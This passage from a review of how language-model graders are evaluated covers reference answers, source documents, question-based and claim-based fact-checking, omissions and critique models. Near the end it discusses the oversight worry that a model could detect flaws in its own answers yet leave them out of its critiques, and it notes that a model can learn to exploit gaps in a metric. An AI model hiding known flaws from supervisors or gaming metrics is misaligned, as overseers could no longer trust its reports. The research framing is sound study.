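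The pattern was the same when graders picked the correct response from a pair. On questions it had got wrong, GPT-4o scored 0.30 without a reference and 0.83 with a human one. Good references could also make up for a weaker grader. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded better with the human references than GPT-4o did without them.

The human annotators graded with the same reference answers. A grader given those references therefore shares any mistakes the annotators took from them, which probably inflates the figures in the third column a little. The models are also old. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, and a current model would presumably fail fewer of them. That would leave fewer questions on which a grader can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but it gives no reason to expect better grading on those that remain.

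### A reference the grader writes itself

A grader without an answer key can make one by answering the question first, but as the table shows, this adds no new facts. The grader produces its answer from the question and its training, both of which it already had. Working through the problem before reading someone else's solution may still help it use what it knows.

A grader that uses its own wrong answer as the key, such as $3,000 for Abigail's lease, will accept responses that make the same mistake and reject the correct $7,875. In the paired comparisons, giving GPT-4o its own answers raised its agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly.

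*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied this procedure with 11 graders on 21 sets of tasks. On MMLU Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the procedure beat ordinary step-by-step grading only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. The researchers expect the threshold to differ on other tests.

They also measured how closely a grader's success on a question depended on its own answer being right, after adjusting for whether the answer under review was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset with ordinary grading, and above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 when the grader used a reference it had written itself. Self-written references therefore make it easier to choose a grader, because a model's exam score predicts how well it will grade, but they don't show which of its verdicts are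 wrong.

The adjustment matters because a simple split between questions a grader can and cannot answer is misleading. On MMLU Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% on questions it had answered correctly and 35% on the others. F1 combines the share of correct answers that the grader accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. Much of this gap came from leniency. On average, the graders in the study accepted 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. This lowers F1 only a little on easy questions, where most answers are right, but a lot on hard ones. The comparison across each row of the earlier table avoids the problem because it keeps the questions and responses the same and changes only the reference.

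### Taking away the source

The example of the second floor and its missing price comes from a larger set of experiments by Kumar and colleagues on how much a source helps a grader. They ran each of three graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the source under the same instructions.

In three of their datasets, people labeled errors that contradict a source or aren't supported by it. RAGTruth contains answers written from supplied material such as retrieved passages, with the faulty text marked. FRANK contains news summaries with a label for each sentence. LLM-AggreFact combines eleven collections of claims and pairs each claim with a document that may or may not support it.

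| Dataset | Measure | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, 1,100 claims, three graders | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| RAGTruth, 300 answers, three graders | F1 on the marked text | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| FRANK, 632 sentences, one grader | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |

On the two datasets where three graders were tested, the worst grader with the source document did better than the best grader without it. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet without the document the three graders' balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact differed by only 0.022. The document helped in all eleven collections.

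Most of the improvement on FRANK came from fewer false alarms. Without the article, the grader flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. On RAGTruth answers with no errors, graders without the source marked 73% to 80% of the text as wrong.

This is the opposite of the leniency in other experiments, such as the one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly nine in ten wrong exam answers. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave their graders a list of error types to look for, and on FRANK they counted a sentence as flagged if any of three runs flagged it. A grader without evidence can be too strict or too lenient, depending on how the task is presented. In both experiments, its verdict depended little on whether the output was correct.

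Supplying the source helped little on long documents from HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated outputs, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. When the researchers had the grader restate the document before judging, the score fell to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. A grader can fail to find evidence even when it is in the input.

### Which errors become visible

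If the location of the evidence is what matters, seeing the source should help graders most with errors they cannot detect from the output alone. To test this, Kumar and colleagues took 49 error categories from four datasets. Before scoring the graders, they rated each category by how much of the evidence lies outside the output.

The results broadly matched the prediction. Access to the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when the evidence lay entirely outside the output, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely inside. The rank correlation between the rating and the gain was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the categories were in the same order on both.

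The losses occurred in translations out of English, where adding the English original lowered the grader's performance by 7 to 11 points. The researchers suggest that the original made the grader focus on meaning, in a target language that it handles less well. Without these two language pairs, the correlation drops to 0.58, just below the 0.6 threshold they had set. Many of the 49 categories come from the same dataset, so they are not independent.

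The category result has another weakness that affects many of these experiments. When a grader writes its complaints in its own words, the experimenters need a way to decide whether each complaint refers to an error that the annotators marked. Kumar and colleagues used two methods. In the first, a small language model made this decision. By this method, on 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it.

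The second method gave the grader credit for quoting the marked text, whatever its complaint was. By that count, the grader found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it, so the benefit of having the source disappears. The reason is fairly clear, since a grader that quotes most of an answer as faulty will also quote the real errors. That makes the first method more believable, but no person checked its decisions. A second language model repeated the matching on a sample from RAGTruth and agreed with 92% to 96% of those decisions.

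The FRANK result depends on such matching, but the LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth results in the table above do not, so those two deserve the most weight.

The three authors work at a company, Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before the runs, but in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot verify the timing. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. They derived quantitative predictions from their theory of what a grader needs, and most of these failed. But the basic contrast between graders with and without a source held up across datasets and across models from two companies.

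### Material that helps and material that misleads

Any document might look useful to a grader, so Kumar and colleagues also gave the grader passages of the same kind and length from a different question.

| Source given to the grader | Share of marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another question's passages | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right passages | 92% | 7.5 |

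The grader found more errors with the wrong passages than with none, but only because it flagged more of everything, correct or not. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by at most 5 points.

When given only the three sentences from the right source closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the grader found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when given the whole source. It made slightly more false complaints with the excerpts. Requiring the grader to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer, with almost no loss in errors found. Choosing the right passage for a grader seems to matter more than supplying a lot of text.

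The most surprising result was that adding the question made the grader wrongly flag more correct answers. On short questions from HaluEval, it flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer, 54% when also given the question, and 15% when given the supporting facts as well.

The researchers attribute this result to the grader thinking of its own answer when it sees the question, then treating that answer as the key. If so, the grader is writing its own reference without being asked, which causes the same problems as asking it to write one. They could not isolate the cause because the instructions were also worded differently in the two conditions. A grader that sees only the answer must also be relying partly on what false answers in this dataset tend to look like, and those cues may be missing elsewhere. Many people give a grader the question but no evidence, so the result is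 a reason to check how a grader behaves in that setup, though not a good reason to hide the question.

### References that are wrong

So far, a human-written reference has looked like the safest thing to give a grader, but its safety depends on whether the reference is correct and the grader reads it properly.

Checking an answer against a reference is harder than it sounds, because the grader has to find the final answer in a page of reasoning and recognise the same value written in a different form. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, each with a correct reference. The best grader, the open model gpt-oss-120b, was right 95.9% of the time. A program that compares mathematical expressions by fixed rules was right 67% of the time, and did little better than chance on multiple-choice and free-text answers.

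Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. The best accuracy on this set was 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely above the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer. These answers are unusual by design, so the results are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, but they do show that graders with a correct answer key can still make mistakes when comparing answers to it.

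The answer key may also be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found faults in 15. Some of the 15 gave the wrong answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

To test the effect of a faulty answer key, the researchers edited each expert reference to include a mistake that changed the final answer. They compared the effects on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, because those also had model-written references that humans had confirmed.

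| Reference given to the five graders | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed by humans | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, with a mistake added | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference did no harm, presumably because the graders could see it was irrelevant. A reference with a subtle mistake was much worse than no reference. The graders sometimes noticed the mistake and overruled the reference, but not often enough to prevent the damage.

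The second row of the table is more encouraging. A model's answer, once confirmed, worked nearly as well as one written by an expert, so experts can save time by checking answers instead of writing them. The checking is still necessary, and it has to be good enough to catch a model's convincing mistakes.

### References that are incomplete

A more common fault is a reference list that is accurate but leaves out other correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, annotators fact-checked 400 answers to general-knowledge questions from an existing dataset, which labels answers by whether they agree with a list of references. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong.

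A language model that grades from the same list also marks down correct answers that the list omits. During development, the researchers had collected 26 answers that were labeled wrong but that their annotators accepted. Graders with only the references gave these answers an average score of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders that also had facts retrieved from elsewhere gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

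These errors nearly all go in the same direction, so grading more answers does not average them out. In a pilot study, requiring an exact match with the reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The researchers used exact-match labels to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence, but these rules were far too cautious. When the system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 with the adjusted confidence than with the original, and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a much smaller effect, which could have been chance.

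Their remedy is a grader called FactForm, which normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm consults a short note compiled from Wikipedia. The search for that note uses only the question, so a false answer cannot steer it towards misleading evidence.

On fresh answers, FactForm's error, averaged over correct and wrong answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight graders that used only the references. FactForm was much less likely to reject a correct answer than the language models that had only the references, but more likely than the strictest of them to accept a wrong one. It also makes the grader fill in a fixed form, so the retrieved facts may not account for the whole gain.

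### References that the grader ignores

A grader may also disregard the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct keys with false ones. If the key to a question about a goalkeeper changes from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, a grader told to follow the key should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". Thirteen models graded both kinds of answer against both the correct and the false key, so guessing would be right half the time.

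GPT-4o graded answers to science questions correctly 98.5% of the time when given the original key. When the key was replaced with a random answer from another question, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, no better than guessing. The most common error was rejecting an answer that plainly matched the false key. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

The failures were worse when the model's own beliefs were stronger. They almost disappeared when the model believed the false key. They were worse when the false key named somebody famous, and milder on questions about facts that change quickly.

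Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points when the false key was random, but helped when the false key was plausible. Larger models did not consistently follow instructions better. However, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

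It is reasonable for a grader to doubt an absurd key. Doubting the key does harm when the key is right and the model's belief is wrong or out of date. This seems to happen less often than the headline figures suggest, because the models deferred to the key more readily on fast-changing facts. GPT-4o also followed the expert references closely on the finance questions it had got wrong.

Plausible false keys are a larger practical worry. Every grader in the main comparison followed them more closely than random ones, and the mistakes left in real answer keys are usually plausible. A grader therefore offers little protection against errors in its key.

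### One acceptable answer or many

Even a correct reference can mislead a grader. Kumar and colleagues gave the grader FRANK's human-written summary of each article as a reference.

| Material given to the grader | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

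Giving the grader only the reference summary did not help. Adding the summary to the article removed most of the article's benefit, even though the grader still had all the evidence it needed. Two repeat runs gave almost the same scores, but all the runs used the same grader and dataset.

A summary leaves out most of the article, so two good summaries can include different details. When a sentence is faithful to the article but has no counterpart in the reference, the grader tends to report it as unsupported. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the behaviour of COMET, the translation score that reacted far more to a wrong reference than to a wrong original.

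Questions with a single correct answer gave the opposite result. On 500 pairs of correct and false answers from HaluEval, the grader's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without the supporting facts or the reference answer, 0.852 with only the facts, and 0.919 with only the reference answer. Adding the reference answer to the facts raised the score by 0.05.

Part of that advantage is automatic because the correct answers in this test repeat the reference word for word. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88%) than with the facts (85%).

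If a task has only one acceptable answer, an answer that differs in substance from the reference must be wrong. If many answers are acceptable, the grader has to check the source to learn whether a different answer is also good. A reference therefore helps most with a name, a date or the result of a calculation. For a summary, a translation or a piece of advice, it is safer to use the reference as an example of an acceptable answer than as evidence of what is true.

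Most real tasks lie between these extremes. Even factual questions can have several correct answers, as the incomplete lists show. On such tasks, a match with the reference is still good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is a reason to look at the evidence before rejecting the answer.

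## Checking facts by asking questions and testing claims

When an output has no reference answer, or differs from the one it has, a grader has to compare the output with evidence. People usually check a summary against an article one detail at a time. Some automatic fact-checkers turn the details into questions and look for the answers in both texts. Others split the output into single claims and look for evidence for each one.

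### Questions from the summary

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a score called QAGS. The idea is that if a summary is faithful to an article, a question about the summary should have the same answer in both texts. The score takes four steps to compute:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
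2. A language model writes questions that those phrases would answer. Filters remove duplicates and questions without an answer, and the 20 most probable questions remain.
3. Another model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary, by copying a phrase from the text.
4. A program compares the words in the two answers. The match, F1, runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words.

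QAGS is the average match. If *A*(*q*, *D*) is the answer to question *q* from the article *D*, *A*(*q*, *S*) is the answer from the summary *S*, and there are *K* questions, then

QAGS = (1/*K*) · Σ F1(*A*(*q*, *D*), *A*(*q*, *S*)).

Suppose the article reads, "The Elm Street bridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracks in two cables. Repairs will cost $3 million." The summary reads, "The Elm Street bridge closed on Friday after engineers found cracks in two cables." It gets the day wrong and leaves out the cost.

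| Question from the summary | Answer from article | Answer from summary | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bridge closed? | Elm Street | Elm Street | 1 |
| When did it close? | Monday | Friday | 0 |
| Who found the damage? | engineers | engineers | 1 |
| What did they find? | cracks | cracks | 1 |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75, and the table shows that the problem is the date. The method can also detect made-up claims. If the summary added that the bridge would reopen in May, the question "When will the bridge reopen?" would have no answer in the article.

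The missing cost doesn't affect the score, because the questions are drawn only from what the summary includes. A summary that read only "The Elm Street bridge closed" would score a perfect 1.

### Questions from the article

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions that come from the article. Their score has two halves. Precision works much like QAGS, so it is 0.75 for the bridge summary. Recall measures how much of the important information in the article is also in the summary:

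Recall = Σ *W*(*q*) · *P*(*q*) / Σ *W*(*q*).

Here *q* ranges over the questions from the article, *W*(*q*) is the importance of question *q*, and *P*(*q*) is the answering model's estimate of the probability that the summary contains an answer to it. The calculation below for the example uses invented weights and rounds each probability to 0 or 1.

| Question from the article | Weight | Answer in summary? |
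|---|---|---|
| Which bridge closed? | 0.8 | 1 |
| When did it close? | 0.6 | 1 |
| Who found the damage? | 0.2 | 1 |
| What did they find? | 0.8 | 1 |
| How much will repairs cost? | 0.6 | 0 |

Recall is 2.4/3.0, or 0.80. QuestEval combines the halves as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.77.

The question about cost shows that the summary leaves the cost out. The question about the date gets full credit even though the summary's date is wrong, because recall depends only on whether the summary has an answer. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule so that a summary would not lose credit for writing "ACL" where the article has "Association for Computational Linguistics". The wrong date therefore lowers only precision and the missing cost lowers only recall, so the separate precision and recall scores are more informative than the combined score.

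To set the weights, Scialom and colleagues trained a model on news summaries written by people, treating a question as important if the human summary answered it. QuestEval therefore needs no reference for the summary it is grading, but its weights come from reference summaries of other articles. Importance also depends on the reader. As the researchers point out, the buyer and the seller may want different information from the same contract.

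### Where the chain breaks

Every step can go wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions by hand, along with the answers from both texts.

| Failure | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The question makes no sense | 8.75% |
| The summary it came from does not answer it | 3% |
| The model answers wrongly from the summary | 1.75% |
| The model answers wrongly from the article | 32.5% |
| Both answers are right but the wording differs too much | 8% |

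Most failures happened because the answering model had trouble with the article. In an example about mummified birds, the model found no answer to the question of who used DNA samples, although the article described the scientists who collected them. Asked where the birds were found, it answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers are correct, but they scored 0 because they share no words.

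Models have improved much since 2020, but the same problems can return when the answering model is small. In *QFS-Composer*, Đuranović and Robnik Šikonja (2026) adapted both scores to Slovene and tried them on summaries of 21 news texts. Because of memory limits, they fed the answering model 350 characters at a time, and it sometimes missed answers in the text. They also attribute low QuestEval scores on valid summaries to paraphrasing. Their summaries responded to a user's request, so some left information out on purpose, but recall penalizes such omissions.

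Question-based checks miss some errors because no question tests for them. QAGS builds its questions around names and noun phrases, so it can miss a changed verb. If an article reports that a council approved a new bridge and the summary says the council rejected it, the question might be "What did the council reject?" The answering model could copy "a new bridge" from both texts, and the answers would match perfectly. A model trained to raise its QuestEval score can learn to exploit such gaps.

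### What a correlation cannot show

Researchers validated these scores by comparing them with human ratings of the same summaries. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, shown here multiplied by 100, so 0 means no linear relationship and 100 means a perfect one.

| Human ratings of factual consistency | QAGS | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, 235 summaries | 54.5 | not reported |
| XSUM, 239 summaries | 17.5 | 29.0 to 30.4 |
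| SummEval | 20.4 | 42.0 to 43.7 |

These results were improvements at the time. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the best score based on word overlap with a reference had a correlation of only 29.7 with human ratings. But a correlation of 30 means that the scores account for about 9% of the variation in the human ratings, and a correlation of 17.5 means about 3%. The correlations are low partly because the ratings were unreliable, since annotators agreed only modestly on XSUM.

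In the XSUM test, QAGS also had access to the reference summary. XSUM uses each article's opening sentence as the human-written summary and the remaining text as the source. The source often lacks details such as first names, so Wang and colleagues put the opening sentence back for both the annotators and QAGS.

QAGS did far worse on SummEval than in its original test, although both use CNN/Daily Mail articles. The summaries and raters were different, and Scialom and colleagues used their own version of QAGS, all of which may have contributed. A metric's correlation with human ratings on one set of summaries is therefore a weak guide to its correlation on another.

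Even a high correlation would not show that individual verdicts are right. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, but many more summaries would clear a fixed pass mark. The correlation may also barely change if the score misses rare but serious errors, such as five summaries in a thousand that reverse the article's conclusion.

The two halves of QuestEval seem to measure different things, as the bridge example suggests. On SummEval, precision alone had a correlation of 46.5 with ratings of consistency and 22.2 with ratings of relevance (the balance of important and excess information). Recall alone had correlations of 30.5 and 37.6. Precision alone also correlated better with consistency than the combined score did, so counting omissions made QuestEval slightly worse at measuring factual accuracy.

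### Testing one claim at a time

Many newer checkers test statements directly instead of writing questions. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies written by language models into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They then checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score for a biography is

*f*(*y*) = supported facts in *y* / all facts in *y*,

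and a model's FActScore is the average over the requests it did not decline. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, because 40% of the sentences from ChatGPT, the subject of one test, mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's score in 2023 was 58%.

Like QAGS, FActScore does not penalize omissions. The bridge summary splits into four facts: the bridge closed, it closed on Friday, engineers found cracks, and the cracks were in two cables. The article supports three of them, so the score is again 0.75, and the missing cost has no effect. FActScore also gives every fact equal weight, and a model can raise its score by stating only facts that are likely to be supported.

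Min and colleagues also automated the checking, and report that the automated score for a model came within 2% of the human score. These scores are averages, so opposite errors cancel. If a checker wrongly accepts ten facts in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others, its overall score is exactly right even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong.

In 2024, a checker called SAFE searched the web instead of Wikipedia. According to Badshah and colleagues, it uses a language model to split a long answer into facts, search Google for each one and reason about the results. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses four similar checkers. One rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name, and then searches up to five times. Another reduces the number of searches by judging a claim immediately when its confidence is very high. Some other methods use no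 source and compare repeated answers from the same model.

Splitting text into claims is fairly reliable when the text is simple. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses, mostly on factual topics such as biographies. One claim misstated the response, 13 needed more context to make sense, and the model had left out three others.

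The harder problem is combining the verdicts on the parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting claims raised fact-checking accuracy on five tests, by 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple and by 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. But it gives the whole claim the verdict that most of its parts received, so a statement with two true parts and one false part would pass. *DeepFact* (2026), which concerns long research reports written by AI, instead marks a whole sentence as contradictory or inconclusive if any part of it is.

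The strict rule is logically right, but each extra part is another chance for the checker to reject a supported sentence by mistake. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries a compromise, breaking up only complicated sentences. Its program maps the names and other entities in a sentence and the links between them. If everything connects and no two entities are more than three links apart, a model checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, the model checks the links one by one and runs another search for any it cannot settle.

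### Supported by a source, and true

All these checkers test whether some source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the newspaper was mistaken and the Elm Street bridge closed on a Sunday, a summary with "Monday" would be supported but false. If the summary added that the bridge opened in 1932, that could be true but would be unsupported. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) follows the usual convention and counts a true claim as unsupported when the supplied document does not establish it.

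Min and colleagues chose to measure support rather than truth because sources can conflict and users differ in which ones they trust. The label "unsupported" can cover very different cases. They examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 43% of them. Another 23% were missing from Wikipedia where a reader would expect to find them, such as a film role not listed on an actress's page. In 10% of cases the annotators had made a mistake, typically because the information was on a different page. *DeepFact* separates "inconclusive" from "contradictory" for this kind of reason, but many tests merge them.

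The right standard depends on the task. A summary of a contract should not include terms from another contract, even if they are accurate. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the checkers compare each claim in a summary with the article and the web together. This tests accuracy more than faithfulness to the article, because a true detail that the article lacks can pass.

Searching the web makes a grader more accurate. Badshah and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade its own answers to deliberately ambiguous questions and compared its verdicts with those of three human graders.

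| Evidence available to the grader | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| One search | 0.65 |
| One search, with a summary and a check for gaps | 0.74 |
| Three rounds of searching, summarising and checking | 0.91 |

The last figure fell to 0.85 and 0.70 with two other search engines. Of 100 cases in which the full method disagreed with people, 32 came from misreading accurate evidence and only 15 from incomplete evidence. The method also has no way to discount web pages that repeat the same falsehood.

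### Automatic fact-checkers in 2026

When the evidence is already available, the remaining task is to decide whether a document supports a claim, which is called entailment. The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, the eleven collections of claims and documents that Kumar and colleagues also used. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that the best single model on LLM-AggreFact's public leaderboard in November 2026 had an average balanced accuracy of 79.45%. Their system, which combines the verdicts of three models, scored 79.51%, a difference well within the margin of error. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they released its verdicts so others can recompute the score.

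The top five systems on the leaderboard are "decision models", which return a probability and no text. The general-purpose models that Kumar and colleagues tested scored about the same on a smaller sample when they had the document. Scores also vary widely between the collections that make up the average. The leading systems score around 90% on REVEAL, which tests chains of reasoning, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts.

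Similar scores can conceal different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with two of its component models on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The decision model accepts about a third of the unsupported claims, and the general-purpose model about a fifth. Do Rosario and Atef of CustomGPT.ai found the same pattern on 495 claims. The decision model Jev had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra 14.1%. GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much per claim. The test probably understates what GPT-6 Astra can do, because the model answered most of the claims without reasoning.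 With a setting that allowed more reasoning, it still reasoned very little and accepted 13.1% of the unsupported claims.

The value of a checker also depends on how common errors are. In RAGTruth, the largest collection, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore rejects 90.8% of them and accepts 84.9% of the supported claims, for a balanced accuracy of nearly 88%. At those rates, it would correctly reject about 1,150 claims and wrongly reject about 2,280, so two in three rejections would be wrong. But less than 1% of the claims it accepts are unsupported, compared with 8% before checking. A checker like this is useful for filtering text when somebody has time to review what it rejects.

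It performs worse on summaries of long news articles, which are often accurate except for one detail. GauntletScore ranks first on the leaderboard for this collection but caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims. The decision model in the table caught 21.

### Omissions

A summary can pass all of these tests and still leave out a condition that changes its meaning. An omitted fact leaves no text to verify, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

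Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the rest it had an added or altered one. They tried eight ways of having a language model review a note alongside the transcript, and measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the clean one. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

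The graders had all the necessary evidence in the transcript, but they failed to use it because the question "Is anything missing?" gave them nothing specific to look for. Changing the wording and taking votes did not solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appeared in the note helped, and this is close to what QuestEval does with questions from the article. Doing this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the flawed notes, with false alarms on 2.7% of clean ones. Doing it all in one request caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions missed most omissions, and they did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

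*COVERAGE-TRACE* changes one fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes a less probable continuation for a language model. If the change makes no difference, the summary probably does not contain that fact. The test works much worse when the fact is paraphrased, so it partly detects shared wording.

A list of missing facts is useful only if someone can tell which ones matter, since every summary leaves most things out. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details, the models' agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). In a later comparison with different models and a written guide, kappa was 0.66. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) instead trained a model to predict which sentences from a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary, using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widespread. The system then flags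 important sentences that an AI summary does not cover, for $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

A system that learns from clinicians' notes which facts are important may also learn to overlook the facts that clinicians leave out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 human-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the collection where they counted discrepancies by type, more than half were missing facts.

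## Planted and labelled errors as tests of critique models

Critique models, which write down specific flaws in an answer, are hard to test without a reference answer because nobody has a complete list of the flaws they should report.

One way to test a critique model is to plant a flaw in an answer and check whether the model reports it. For example, a programmer can change a working program so that it skips the last item in a list. Experts can also mark the flaws in existing answers. In both cases, the basic score is the share of known flaws that the model reports.

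Scoring a critique model only on whether it finds the planted flaw would reward a model that flags everything, so testers also need to count false alarms. These are harder to count, because a criticism that doesn't match the planted flaw may describe a real one that nobody had noticed.

### Helping people find flaws

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had people summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and then critique summaries that a model had produced. They trained an early critic to imitate both the summaries and the critiques. In one example, a summary gives a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

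The researchers then asked people to list as many flaws as they could in new summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model. People with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong with 78% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54% for people working alone.

The list might have been longer only because the critiques led people to make bad complaints. To test this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and describe the flaw.

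| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Complaints that the summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The extra complaints were about as reliable as the others, so the critiques helped. But people with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took at most ten minutes.

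Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, while graders in the experiments on clinical notes missed most omissions. These results are consistent because every summary leaves something out, and naming any omission is much easier than naming the particular one that a tester has planted.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A critic may miss a flaw because the model does not detect it, or because the model detects it but does not put it into words. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model:

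- **Generating** is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- **Discriminating** is the average quality of the better of two answers, where the model picks the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing** is the average quality of the better of two answers, where the model writes a critique of each and a person picks the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

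Suppose the model produces 100 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one flawed one. Random picks would be right in about 50 pairs. If the model picks the sound answer in 80 pairs, and a person using its critiques picks it in 65, then in at least 15 pairs the model picked the sound answer but its critiques did not lead the person to it.

Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at discriminating than critiquing on summaries, and the gap did not shrink as models got larger. The same gap appeared on satisfiability problems, where a critique names a clause that the proposed values fail to satisfy. Models were better at critiquing on addition and reading comprehension. Overall, there was no clear trend towards critiques catching up with discrimination.

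The gap matters for oversight because a model might produce answers with flaws that it can detect but that its critiques omit, leaving the person supervising it with no objection to check. However, a gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a specific flaw and left it out. As the researchers point out, a discriminator might rate a summary as flawed because it is written in the style of a careless author, without having found any error in it.

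Models also have trouble critiquing answers to questions they find hard. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured a model's uncertainty by how much its answers varied when it was asked the same question many times. Critiques were least accurate on the questions where uncertainty was highest, and models had particular difficulty criticising their own answers.

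### Tampering with code

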